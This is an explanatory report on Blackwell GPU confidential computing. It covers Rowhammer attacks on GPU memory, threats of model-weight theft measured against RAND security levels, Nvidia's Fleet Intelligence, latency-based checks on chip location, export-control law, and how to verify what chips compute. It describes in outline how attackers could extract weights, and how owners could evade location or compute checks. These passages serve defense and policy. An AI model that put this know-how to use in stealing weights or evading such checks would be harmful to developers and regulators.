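None of these leaks revealed model weights or prompts. In the slides for their talk, Gu and colleagues conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For example, patterns of commands might still reveal part of a model's structure. Before CPUs and GPUs encrypted their traffic, other researchers reconstructed AI models by observing memory and PCIe. Encryption makes reconstructing models this way much harder, and nobody appears to have done it against confidential mode.

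Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team. Nvidia doesn't appear to have responded publicly, and it is unclear whether newer drivers or Blackwell GPUs have the same leaks. The largest gap in what outsiders know is still the ordinary CUDA path, which carries most of a customer's work.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

A Rowhammer attacker needs only permission to run a program on the GPU. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, charge can leak from the rows beside it and flip their bits, even if those rows belong to another program.

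In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this to change a GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. Their program could then read and alter all of the GPU's memory, including another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also exploited a flaw in Nvidia's driver to take control of the host computer, even though the IOMMU, which is supposed to limit the memory a device can reach, was turned on. The whole attack took less than 20 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

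The test card was an RTX A6000, an Ampere workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Its error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits, was off. ECC can slow such a card by up to 10%, and the researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default. They reported their findings to Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its Rowhammer advice, which at the time was to turn ECC on.

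In August 2026, a team that included three of the same researchers showed that this advice wasn't enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report about 114,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 45 for GPUBreach. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small piece of data, which ECC can't repair. The team gained the same unauthorized access on an A6000 with ECC on. They tested three other workstation cards only with ECC off, because the cloud provider they rented from didn't offer the setting, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* extends the result to all four.

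In new guidance published on August 21, Nvidia advises customers to combine ECC with the IOMMU and to use data-center GPUs for more sensitive work, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. The problem is in the memory chips, so a driver update can't fully solve it.

The B200 and B300 use HBM, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with that memory. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor team found no flips on HBM, or on GDDR7, the memory in the RTX PRO 6000. This is only moderate evidence that HBM is more resistant, because the team developed its access patterns for GDDR6, and GDDR6 with ECC had also looked safe until the team found better patterns. Nvidia's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect.

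Confidential mode also makes the attack harder to attempt, although neither team tested that mode. A confidential GPU belongs to one CVM at a time, so another customer can't run a program on it, and the firewall keeps the operator out of its memory. The remaining risk comes from software that customers run themselves inside the CVM, such as code downloaded with a model.

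## Whether it can keep model weights from being stolen

A model's weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cites reports that weights leaked from Meta in 2023 and from Mistral in January 2024.

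Without confidential mode, the weights sit in GPU memory as plaintext while the model runs. They usually pass through the CPU's memory as plaintext too. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers could avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for AI inference. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.

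### From the developer's storage to the GPU

In confidential mode, the developer encrypts the finished model and copies the ciphertext to storage near the GPUs. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) starts at the same site, passes attestation and receives the decryption key. It decrypts the weights in its private memory, and Nvidia's software encrypts them again for transfer to the GPU.

| Place | Form of the weights | Who could still copy them |
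|---|---|---|
| Developer's training and research machines | Plaintext | Staff with access, or anyone who breaks in |
| Storage at the data center | Ciphertext | Anyone who can read the storage, but they also need the key |
| Key service | Key only | Whoever can change the rules for releasing the key, if they also have the ciphertext |
| CVM's private memory | Plaintext to software in the CVM, ciphertext on the memory bus | Privileged software in the CVM |
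| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Ciphertext | Nobody without the session keys |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Programs the CVM runs on the GPU, or someone who can probe inside the chip package |

Serving a model in confidential mode doesn't protect the copies in the first row. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the plaintext copies after encryption, or training the model inside a TEE as well.

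A thief could store the encrypted weights until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. Most models lose value as newer ones overtake them, but one that could help build weapons would still be dangerous years later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but someone who took over the developer's administrator account could give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machine keeps the key away from the provider, but the developer has to secure an outside connection and write the attestation checks correctly. A service inside the TEE never exposes the key, but some CVMs have no easy way to save the key before they shut down.

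A weakness of the current Blackwell design is that software in the CVM handles the weights in plaintext before they reach the GPU. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls for GPUs that let weights stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. An accelerator could receive the decryption key itself, so that the CPU would only pass along ciphertext. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the CPU.

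### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Restricted access to weights; at least two people approve sensitive code |
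| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, or special hardware that can't output the weights |

At SL4, RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing. The TEE must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stay there. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

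A developer can meet the conditions for keys and code, but not with the usual setup, in which a broker outside the TEE holds the key. The physical condition depends on the hardware, and TEE.fail showed that current server CPUs don't meet it. A Blackwell server in confidential mode therefore falls short of SL4, no matter how carefully the developer sets it up.

RAND noted in 2024 that GPU TEEs lacked physical protection, and Thiergart and colleagues list the same gap for Blackwell two years later. They write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. That claim is slightly too broad, because Nvidia's threat model includes a probe on the PCIe link.

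### What each kind of thief could still do

Ordinary virtual machines already separate customers of the same cloud, so confidential mode helps protect weights from another tenant mainly when that tenant breaks out of their own virtual machine and takes over the host. Confidential mode also assigns each GPU to one confidential virtual machine (CVM) at a time and erases the GPU's memory between sessions.

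Confidential mode makes the biggest difference against **an intruder who controls the host**, because the intruder finds only ciphertext and can't get the key without passing attestation. But the host still carries the CVM's network traffic, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the CVM handles that traffic could let the intruder run code inside the CVM. An intruder with an attestation key stolen from another CPU could also pass off a fake CVM as a real one.

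**A cloud administrator** can do everything that intruder can, and may also control the storage and the key service. Confidential mode stops them from reading the CVM's memory. But if the developer keeps the key in the provider's key service, the administrator may be able to decrypt the stored copy of the weights without accessing the CVM.

A technician with physical access who probes PCIe or Blackwell's NVLink connections would pick up only ciphertext. An interposer on the CPU's memory is much more dangerous, because an attack like TEE.fail would let the technician obtain the model's key on an unprotected machine. At SL4, RAND also requires guards and digital systems that stop any one or two people from reaching the servers without further approval.

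An insider at the developer who can approve a new CVM image can approve one that sends the weights out. Attestation won't prevent this, because the running image is the approved one. Confidential mode can still reduce the number of people who could steal the model, because engineers who can read only the encrypted files can't do it alone. Some of RAND's specialists wanted no more than the low tens of people to have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

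A state can combine all these methods with unknown software flaws, bribery and tampering in the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They object that Blackwell lacks physical protection and relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. If the server is abroad, the local government may also be able to enter the building or pressure the staff.

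### Flaws inside the CVM

The serving program has to use the weights, so an attacker who takes control of it can usually copy them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design doesn't cover. The attacker might need only an ordinary user account, since RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes prompts that cause a server to run an attacker's code. The usual attestation at startup wouldn't reveal such an attack, because the CVM started with the approved image.

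Some legitimate functions could also leak the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one chosen weight, which an attacker could call repeatedly to copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a similar problem on the GPU, where several permitted operations could together copy out data that none could copy alone. They suggest allowing only larger, combined GPU functions that have been checked for such leaks.

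Checking all the code in the CVM is difficult because it may include a Linux kernel, a container system and large libraries such as PyTorch. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass a strict security review. The software also changes often. For example, the patches that remove most of confidential mode's slowdown modify both SGLang and FlashInfer, so a developer who wants the speedup has to audit a new image.

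A malicious update can do the same damage as a flaw. An attacker who breaks into the server that builds the image can add code that doesn't appear in the source, which is another reason to use reproducible builds.

If the developer fixes a flaw in an image but leaves the old version on the key service's approved list, an attacker who controls the host could start the old version, let it obtain the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

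### Smaller images, shared approval and limits on output

The most direct remedy is to put less software in the CVM. NVIDIA's design uses a minimal operating system instead of a standard Linux distribution. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs. They also suggest a loader that works with many models, so the developer doesn't need a new image for each one.

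Shared approval makes it harder for one insider to change the image. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve sensitive code. SL4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The same rules should cover the key service, because anyone who can edit its policy without a second person's approval can decrypt the model.

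Having several people approve every key release would be impractical for a public service that regularly starts new servers. Those people could instead approve each image and let the broker release the key automatically. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until somebody needs it.

Limits on outgoing data could still prevent theft after an attacker takes over the CVM. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND gives an example limit of 400 KB per hour. At four bits per weight, Qwen3.5 397B takes up about 200 GB, so copying it at that rate would take more than 50 years. RAND recommends a large safety margin, partly because a thief might need only some of a model's experts.

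Such limits are much harder to apply to a busy public service. RAND suggests that total output at SL4 might stay below 5% of the weights' size per year. For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights at one byte each, the limit would be about 11 GB a year. The eight-GPU server in Asad and Grunseid's tests produced about 2,500 tokens, or roughly 10 KB of text, per second. At that rate, it would reach the yearly limit in about two weeks.

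RAND's specialists also disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues require a physical limit on bandwidth but acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send. That condition is more realistic for their main use case, a company using its model internally for AI research, than for a public chatbot.

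Somebody also has to enforce the limit outside the CVM, so that compromised software inside it can't turn the limit off. A developer can do this in its own data center. If the server is in a customer's building, the customer controls the network connection, so the limit won't stop them if they are trying to steal the model.

### Imitating a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Confidential mode can't prevent this because customers must be able to read the answers.

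The defenses RAND describes include limiting how many requests an account can make and watching for unusual patterns. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's "thinking tokens", the text of its intermediate reasoning, before an answer leaves the protected area. This would also give an imitator less to learn from.

Protecting weights also doesn't protect the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can convey some of the methods that improve AI systems.

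### Protecting weights and protecting prompts

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the protection of weights and of users' data as separate goals. A system can achieve either one without the other:

| | Protecting weights | Protecting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the protection | Developer | User |
| Who might be the thief | Cloud provider or customer | Cloud provider or developer |
| Who should check attestation | Developer | User |
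| What the image must not do | Reveal the weights | Store or reveal the prompts |

Many commercial products focus on protecting prompts. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a user's prompt so that only an attested server can read it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar service that lets customers check the CVM before sending data. Neither by itself prevents the developer's staff from copying the weights elsewhere.

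The same TEE can protect both model weights and users' queries. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if a company decrypts its weights only inside the TEE, a thief has to break the same protections that guard the queries. But the two goals can conflict, because a developer who can't read prompts will find it harder to spot distillation. The developer could run a filter inside the CVM and count requests outside it, but may see nothing if the server is in a customer's building and has no outside connection.

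### Closed models on customers' own machines

Google's Gemini is the best-known closed model that customers can run on their own Blackwell machines. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) announced on April 9 that Gemini would be available through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running its services in customers' buildings. The announcement named the DGX B200 and HGX B200. The version for networks with no outside connection became generally available in August 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform used both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing.

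It is unclear how much of Gemini ran in confidential mode on Blackwell at that point. Nvidia's standard driver then allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. A model too large for one GPU would have needed Hopper's multi-GPU mode or special software from Nvidia.

A version that connects to Google followed in public preview on September 3, 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). According to Google Cloud's documentation, this version hosts the models in CVMs on Dell XE9680 servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and DDR5 memory. Intel lists that processor generation as affected by TEE.fail, and the server is in the customer's own building. Google may have other safeguards, such as seals or contracts, but confidential mode alone wouldn't stop a determined customer with an interposer.

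Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* describes running Gemini on Dell's XE9780 servers with Blackwell GPUs. Dell claims that models stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". This is true of the links, but the CVM's software and the GPU both use plaintext.

By late 2026, Nvidia also listed a project in which Dell and SpaceXAI protect model weights on Blackwell GPUs in customers' buildings. In another of its examples, the voice AI company Deepgram protects both weights and audio. Nvidia now offers "Confidential Bare Metal," which lets an AI company run and verify a dedicated server itself without trusting the infrastructure provider. These descriptions all come from companies selling the products, and none includes an independent test of whether a customer could extract the weights.

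Anthropic and OpenAI have published less about actual deployments. Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs is a reference design, not a description of how Anthropic serves Claude. It also excludes the links between accelerators, which matter for any model that needs several GPUs. OpenAI's 2024 post is a call for research and investment. In a later statement on deploying models in other countries, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" but didn't say which hardware or protections it would use.

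### How far developers should rely on it

RAND makes the strongest independent case for confidential computing. Its specialists disagreed about many measures but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, and RAND expected it to be a major improvement if developers implemented it correctly. NVIDIA says the protection now slows computation only slightly, which is roughly true with adapted software.

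OpenAI supports the technology but advises caution. It wrote in 2024 that CPU versions have "had their share of vulnerabilities" and that GPU versions wouldn't be flawless either. The TEE.fail attack confirmed the concern about CPUs the following year. Thiergart and colleagues go further and consider current commercial accelerators inadequate for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

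These positions are compatible because RAND doesn't recommend relying on confidential computing alone. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. In a developer's own guarded data center, confidential mode is a worthwhile extra layer against intruders and careless or dishonest administrators.

On a customer's premises, confidential mode may be the main technical barrier between the owner of the server and the weights, and the owner can attack the hardware in private. Developers should therefore put a model on such machines only if they could tolerate its theft. OpenAI says it will assess the risk of each model before deploying it abroad, and that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain environments.

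## Checking which chips are where

A GPU's signed report identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. Governments that restrict chip exports want evidence of both. The United States has limited sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have continued to bring them in. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, enough to build one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

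This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many smuggling schemes nobody has found. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten, which set a minimum. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

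The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that this is difficult because factories outside the United States make most of the chips, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, a case Bloomberg first reported. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced other restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

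### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

Nvidia's main technical response is Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring GPUs in data centers. Most of it deals with ordinary maintenance, such as temperature, power use and failing parts. It also uses the attestation system that Nvidia built for confidential computing. According to NVIDIA, a check works like this:

1. The operator installs an open-source program, the agent, on each server and enrolls the server in the service.
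2. The agent asks the GPU for its measurements, which the GPU signs.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks it and returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.
4. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download a report on the whole fleet.

The service repeats the check every day, or whenever the operator asks. An operator can't fake a pass by editing the agent, because only the GPU has the key that signs the measurements. But Nvidia doesn't describe a signature on the rest of the data, so the operator could probably alter it, including anything that indicates location.

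The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia defines as groups enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Operators seem to declare this location themselves, without Nvidia measuring it. A passing check shows that a genuine GPU signed the evidence, but not where that GPU is. A GPU in Shenzhen could send its evidence through a server in Singapore and pass.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia doesn't say why. It has run an attestation service for the H100 since 2023, so Hopper can sign reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report in which a company representative said that Blackwell has more advanced attestation than Hopper and Ampere. The reason may be that most data centers run their GPUs with confidential mode off and Hopper's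 attestation isn't suited to checking GPUs in that setting, but this is a guess.

The gap matters for enforcement because most chips smuggled in 2024 were probably Hoppers or older, as Nvidia announced Blackwell only in March of that year. Fleet Intelligence can't verify the identity of those chips even if their current owners install it.

### Location from signal delay

Distance puts a lower limit on how long a message takes. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply after a time *t*, the signal has covered the distance *d* twice, so:

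*d ≤ 200,000 km/s × t / 2*

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms), this gives:

*d ≤ 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km*

The server uses its own clock for both the start and the end, so it doesn't have to trust the chip's clock. Suppose the server is in Singapore. The table gives the shortest possible round trip to four cities, assuming a perfectly straight cable:

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
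|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | about 300 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta | about 900 km | 9 ms |
| Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing | about 4,500 km | 45 ms |

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 ms, the chip can't be in Shenzhen or Beijing. It could still be outside Singapore, because a chip in Malaysia or Indonesia could also reply within 10 ms. A reply after 2 ms would rule out Kuala Lumpur too. Using servers in several cities can narrow the area, since each reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server, and the chip's location has to satisfy every limit.

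An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method is useful against smuggling because a smuggler wants a chip in China to seem close to a server in a permitted country. Radio signals through air travel faster than signals in fiber, at nearly 300,000 km per second. A cautious inspector would use that speed and allow 1,500 km for a 10 ms reply, which would still rule out Shenzhen.

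A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because cables take detours and routers add delays. A reply from a chip 300 km away may take as long as one from a chip 1,000 km away on a better connection. An inspector therefore needs servers close to the permitted sites, or honest operators will often fail the test.

### Why the chip itself has to answer

If the server accepts a reply from any computer at the customer's address, the smuggler can leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the timed messages and send the GPUs to Shenzhen. The computer's replies arrive in 2 ms, and the GPUs' signed reports follow later over a slower connection. Both results are genuine, but the timing measures the distance to the cheap computer rather than to the GPUs.

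To prevent this, the server has to send a fresh random number and stop its clock only when the GPU's signed answer arrives. The computer in Singapore can't produce that signature, so it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 ms. The method works only if the GPU's signing key stays inside the GPU, because a thief who extracted it could put it in the Singapore computer.

Signing also takes time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. Schambach and colleagues needed 1.2 seconds for a full attestation. The GPU's signature accounts for only part of that time, but even a tenth of the 1.2 seconds would add 12,000 km, which makes the result useless. An inspector could subtract the normal signing time, but only if no GPU can sign faster. Otherwise a fast signature would make the chip seem nearer than it is. A better design would time a short reply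 that the GPU can compute quickly from a secret the host doesn't have.

The idea of locating chips by timing signals is older than Nvidia's service. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judged signal delay the most promising method because it is harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. It also concluded that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap.

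CSET reached a similar conclusion in 2026 after comparing signal delay, GPS, network-based methods, inventory software, and inspections in person, by mail and by video. Only signal delay and in-person inspections met its standards for security, accuracy, verifiability and repeatability. In CSET's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Feldgoise still warned of "serious limitations" and recommended inspections as a follow-up.

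### What Nvidia's version measures

Nvidia hasn't explained publicly how Fleet Intelligence verifies location. The best account is still the Reuters report of December 2025, which Tom's Hardware relayed. It described software that estimates location by timing communication between customers' systems and Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. Internet geolocation usually identifies the right country but often gets the city wrong. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says the service uses latency, but gives no figure for its precision.

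Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a more precise figure from CSET of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That figure describes signal delay in general and does not come from a test of Nvidia's service. A signal travels that distance and back in 0.32 ms, so reaching that precision would require a server very near the chip and almost no uncertainty about processing time.

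It is also unclear whether the GPU signs the timed reply. The "customer systems" that Tom's Hardware mentions could be the servers that run the agent. If so, a computer in a permitted country could answer for a GPU elsewhere, as in the Singapore example. Fleet Intelligence would then give good evidence that a GPU is genuine but much weaker evidence of its location. Customers and regulators should ask Nvidia whether the GPU itself signs the reply.

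### From optional to required

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, calling it "opt-in" and presenting it as a way to keep GPUs running. The announcement didn't mention smuggling. Nvidia announced the service's general release in a May 2026 blog post, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

That autumn, Nvidia began requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, to use the service. Nvidia said that customers could use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and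 that the service already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

The announcement was part of a wider compliance program. Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer, set up a team to assess national security risks, and promised to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery. Nvidia didn't say when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations the requirement covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

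The 100,000 GPUs show that Nvidia can collect reports on a large scale, but smugglers may have moved more than four times as many chips in two years. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so it might not have covered the Indian pharmaceutical company or the university purchases.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

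The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted a chip. The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". The Commerce Department would choose, so the law might not require signal timing. Rehman objects that periodic audits could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment, and argues for inspections that are random or come at very short notice.

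Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the chip-tracking measures. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

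By early December 2026, negotiators were considering including the Chip Security Act in the annual defense act, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a December 3 Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the first time. That group probably includes the Chip Security Act, but negotiators hadn't yet decided whether to include it in the final text.

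### Chips that Chinese companies use from abroad

A chip can be where its export license says and still do work for a company that couldn't legally import it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would be in the same place whether it was serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Senators raised the same concern at the December 3 hearing. In his opening statement, Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

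The Commerce Department had already issued a rule on this. BIS (2026) announced it on November 15 as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centers in third countries. It took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it has two main parts for data centers:

| What needs a license | Main limit or exception |
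|---|---|
| Advanced chips for a data center that provides computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries | Applies only if the amount of computing is "significant" |
| Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Exempts qualifying users with a US headquarters or parent company, but the exporter must report the transaction |

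Location checks help mainly with the second part. A signal test precise enough to tell Singapore from Malaysia could show that a chip had left the country named in its license. The first part depends on who the customer is, which an operator has to establish from contracts, payments and company ownership. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule worldwide and wants Congress to give the rule a firmer legal basis. Evidence about the work a chip has done could also help, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide it.

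The rule also burdens legitimate customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now had to meet another set of compliance requirements. He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if that would help customers get approval.

### Owners who don't report

A smuggler can leave the agent off the server or disconnect the server from the internet. Training and running an AI model don't require a connection to Nvidia, so the chips would keep working.

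Supporters of location checks reply that a chip's failure to report is itself a reason to investigate. If a cloud company bought 1,000 GPUs and only 600 report, BIS can ask to see the other 400. This works only if somebody keeps a list of which chips should be reporting and who has them, so IAPS recommends combining signal timing with a central registry. Inspectors also need the right to visit, and there must be some penalty for owners who refuse.

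Most chips that stopped reporting would have innocent explanations. If 1% of the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence were down for repairs on a given day, 1,000 would be missing. Inspectors would have to look for large groups of chips that disappeared together and didn't come back, but a patient smuggler could report a few GPUs at a time as broken. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has very limited resources, so false leads could be a serious problem.

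CSET's Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to stop smuggling, and thinks the size of the deterrent effect can't be known. That seems about right, because a smuggler who has to maintain false repair records and a relay in a permitted country takes more risks than one who only has to change a shipping label.

### China's objections and the kill-switch dispute

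According to Tom's Hardware, China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning because it feared the US government could use verification features as backdoors. Some US legislators had proposed tracking devices that could also disable a chip remotely, which helps explain the concern. Nvidia opposed building tracking into the hardware.

Nvidia says its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It describes Fleet Intelligence as customer-installed software that can read the GPU's state but not change it. Customers can inspect the agent's source code and see what data it sends.

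These are good answers to the claim that the agent is a kill switch. A read-only program can report a chip's location without being able to turn the chip off. Nvidia could revoke a smuggled GPU's certificate, which would make the GPU fail attestation but wouldn't stop it from computing. A customer who relied on attestation would refuse to send secrets to that GPU, but a smuggler running their own programs would be largely unaffected.

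The answers are less convincing about backdoors in general. An open-source agent doesn't let outsiders check the closed parts of the GPU's firmware, so a foreign government has to trust Nvidia about what those parts can do. Nvidia's argument that the service is optional is also much weaker now that the company requires it of every neocloud outside the United States.

Those companies also have a more ordinary reason to object, which is that the agent regularly sends a US company data on how heavily they use their GPUs, how much power the chips draw and which parts fail. Nvidia says that customers can verify their chips for BIS audits, but hasn't said whether it will give BIS any of this data outside those audits. A clear limit on such sharing would address a reasonable concern without making the location checks less useful.

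## Checking what a chip has computed

Some AI rules depend on what chips compute, which a regulator can't tell from their location. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on companies to report such figures honestly. Rival states would want better evidence before they limited their own AI programs.

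In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that an inspector has to check both that the work an owner declares is what the chips really did and that the owner did no undeclared work, on either known or hidden chips. The system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheater will look for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has similar goals, including confirming that model evaluations are authentic and that no large training runs take place on known chips.

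A Blackwell server's CPU and GPU reports can together support parts of four claims that an inspector might want to verify:

| Claim | What the signed reports can support today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A given model took a given test | A known CVM image loaded weights with a known hash and produced this score | Evidence that customers get the same model |
| A training run stayed under a limit | A known training program started on up to eight identified GPUs | A signed count of operations and a link between machines |
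| A cluster only serves inference | Each CVM started from an image without training code | Evidence of what the GPUs did between sessions |
| No chips were left out | These particular GPUs answered | A complete list of GPUs to compare with |

A developer can support the inference claim by building an image that loads fixed weights and has no way to change them. But customers usually attest a CVM only at startup, so the owner could shut it down at night, reset the GPUs, train with confidential mode off and restore the approved image in the morning. Inspectors could make this riskier for the owner by demanding new reports at random times. Even a cluster that only runs inference can contribute to training, because its answers can become training data for another model.

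### Testing a model without seeing it

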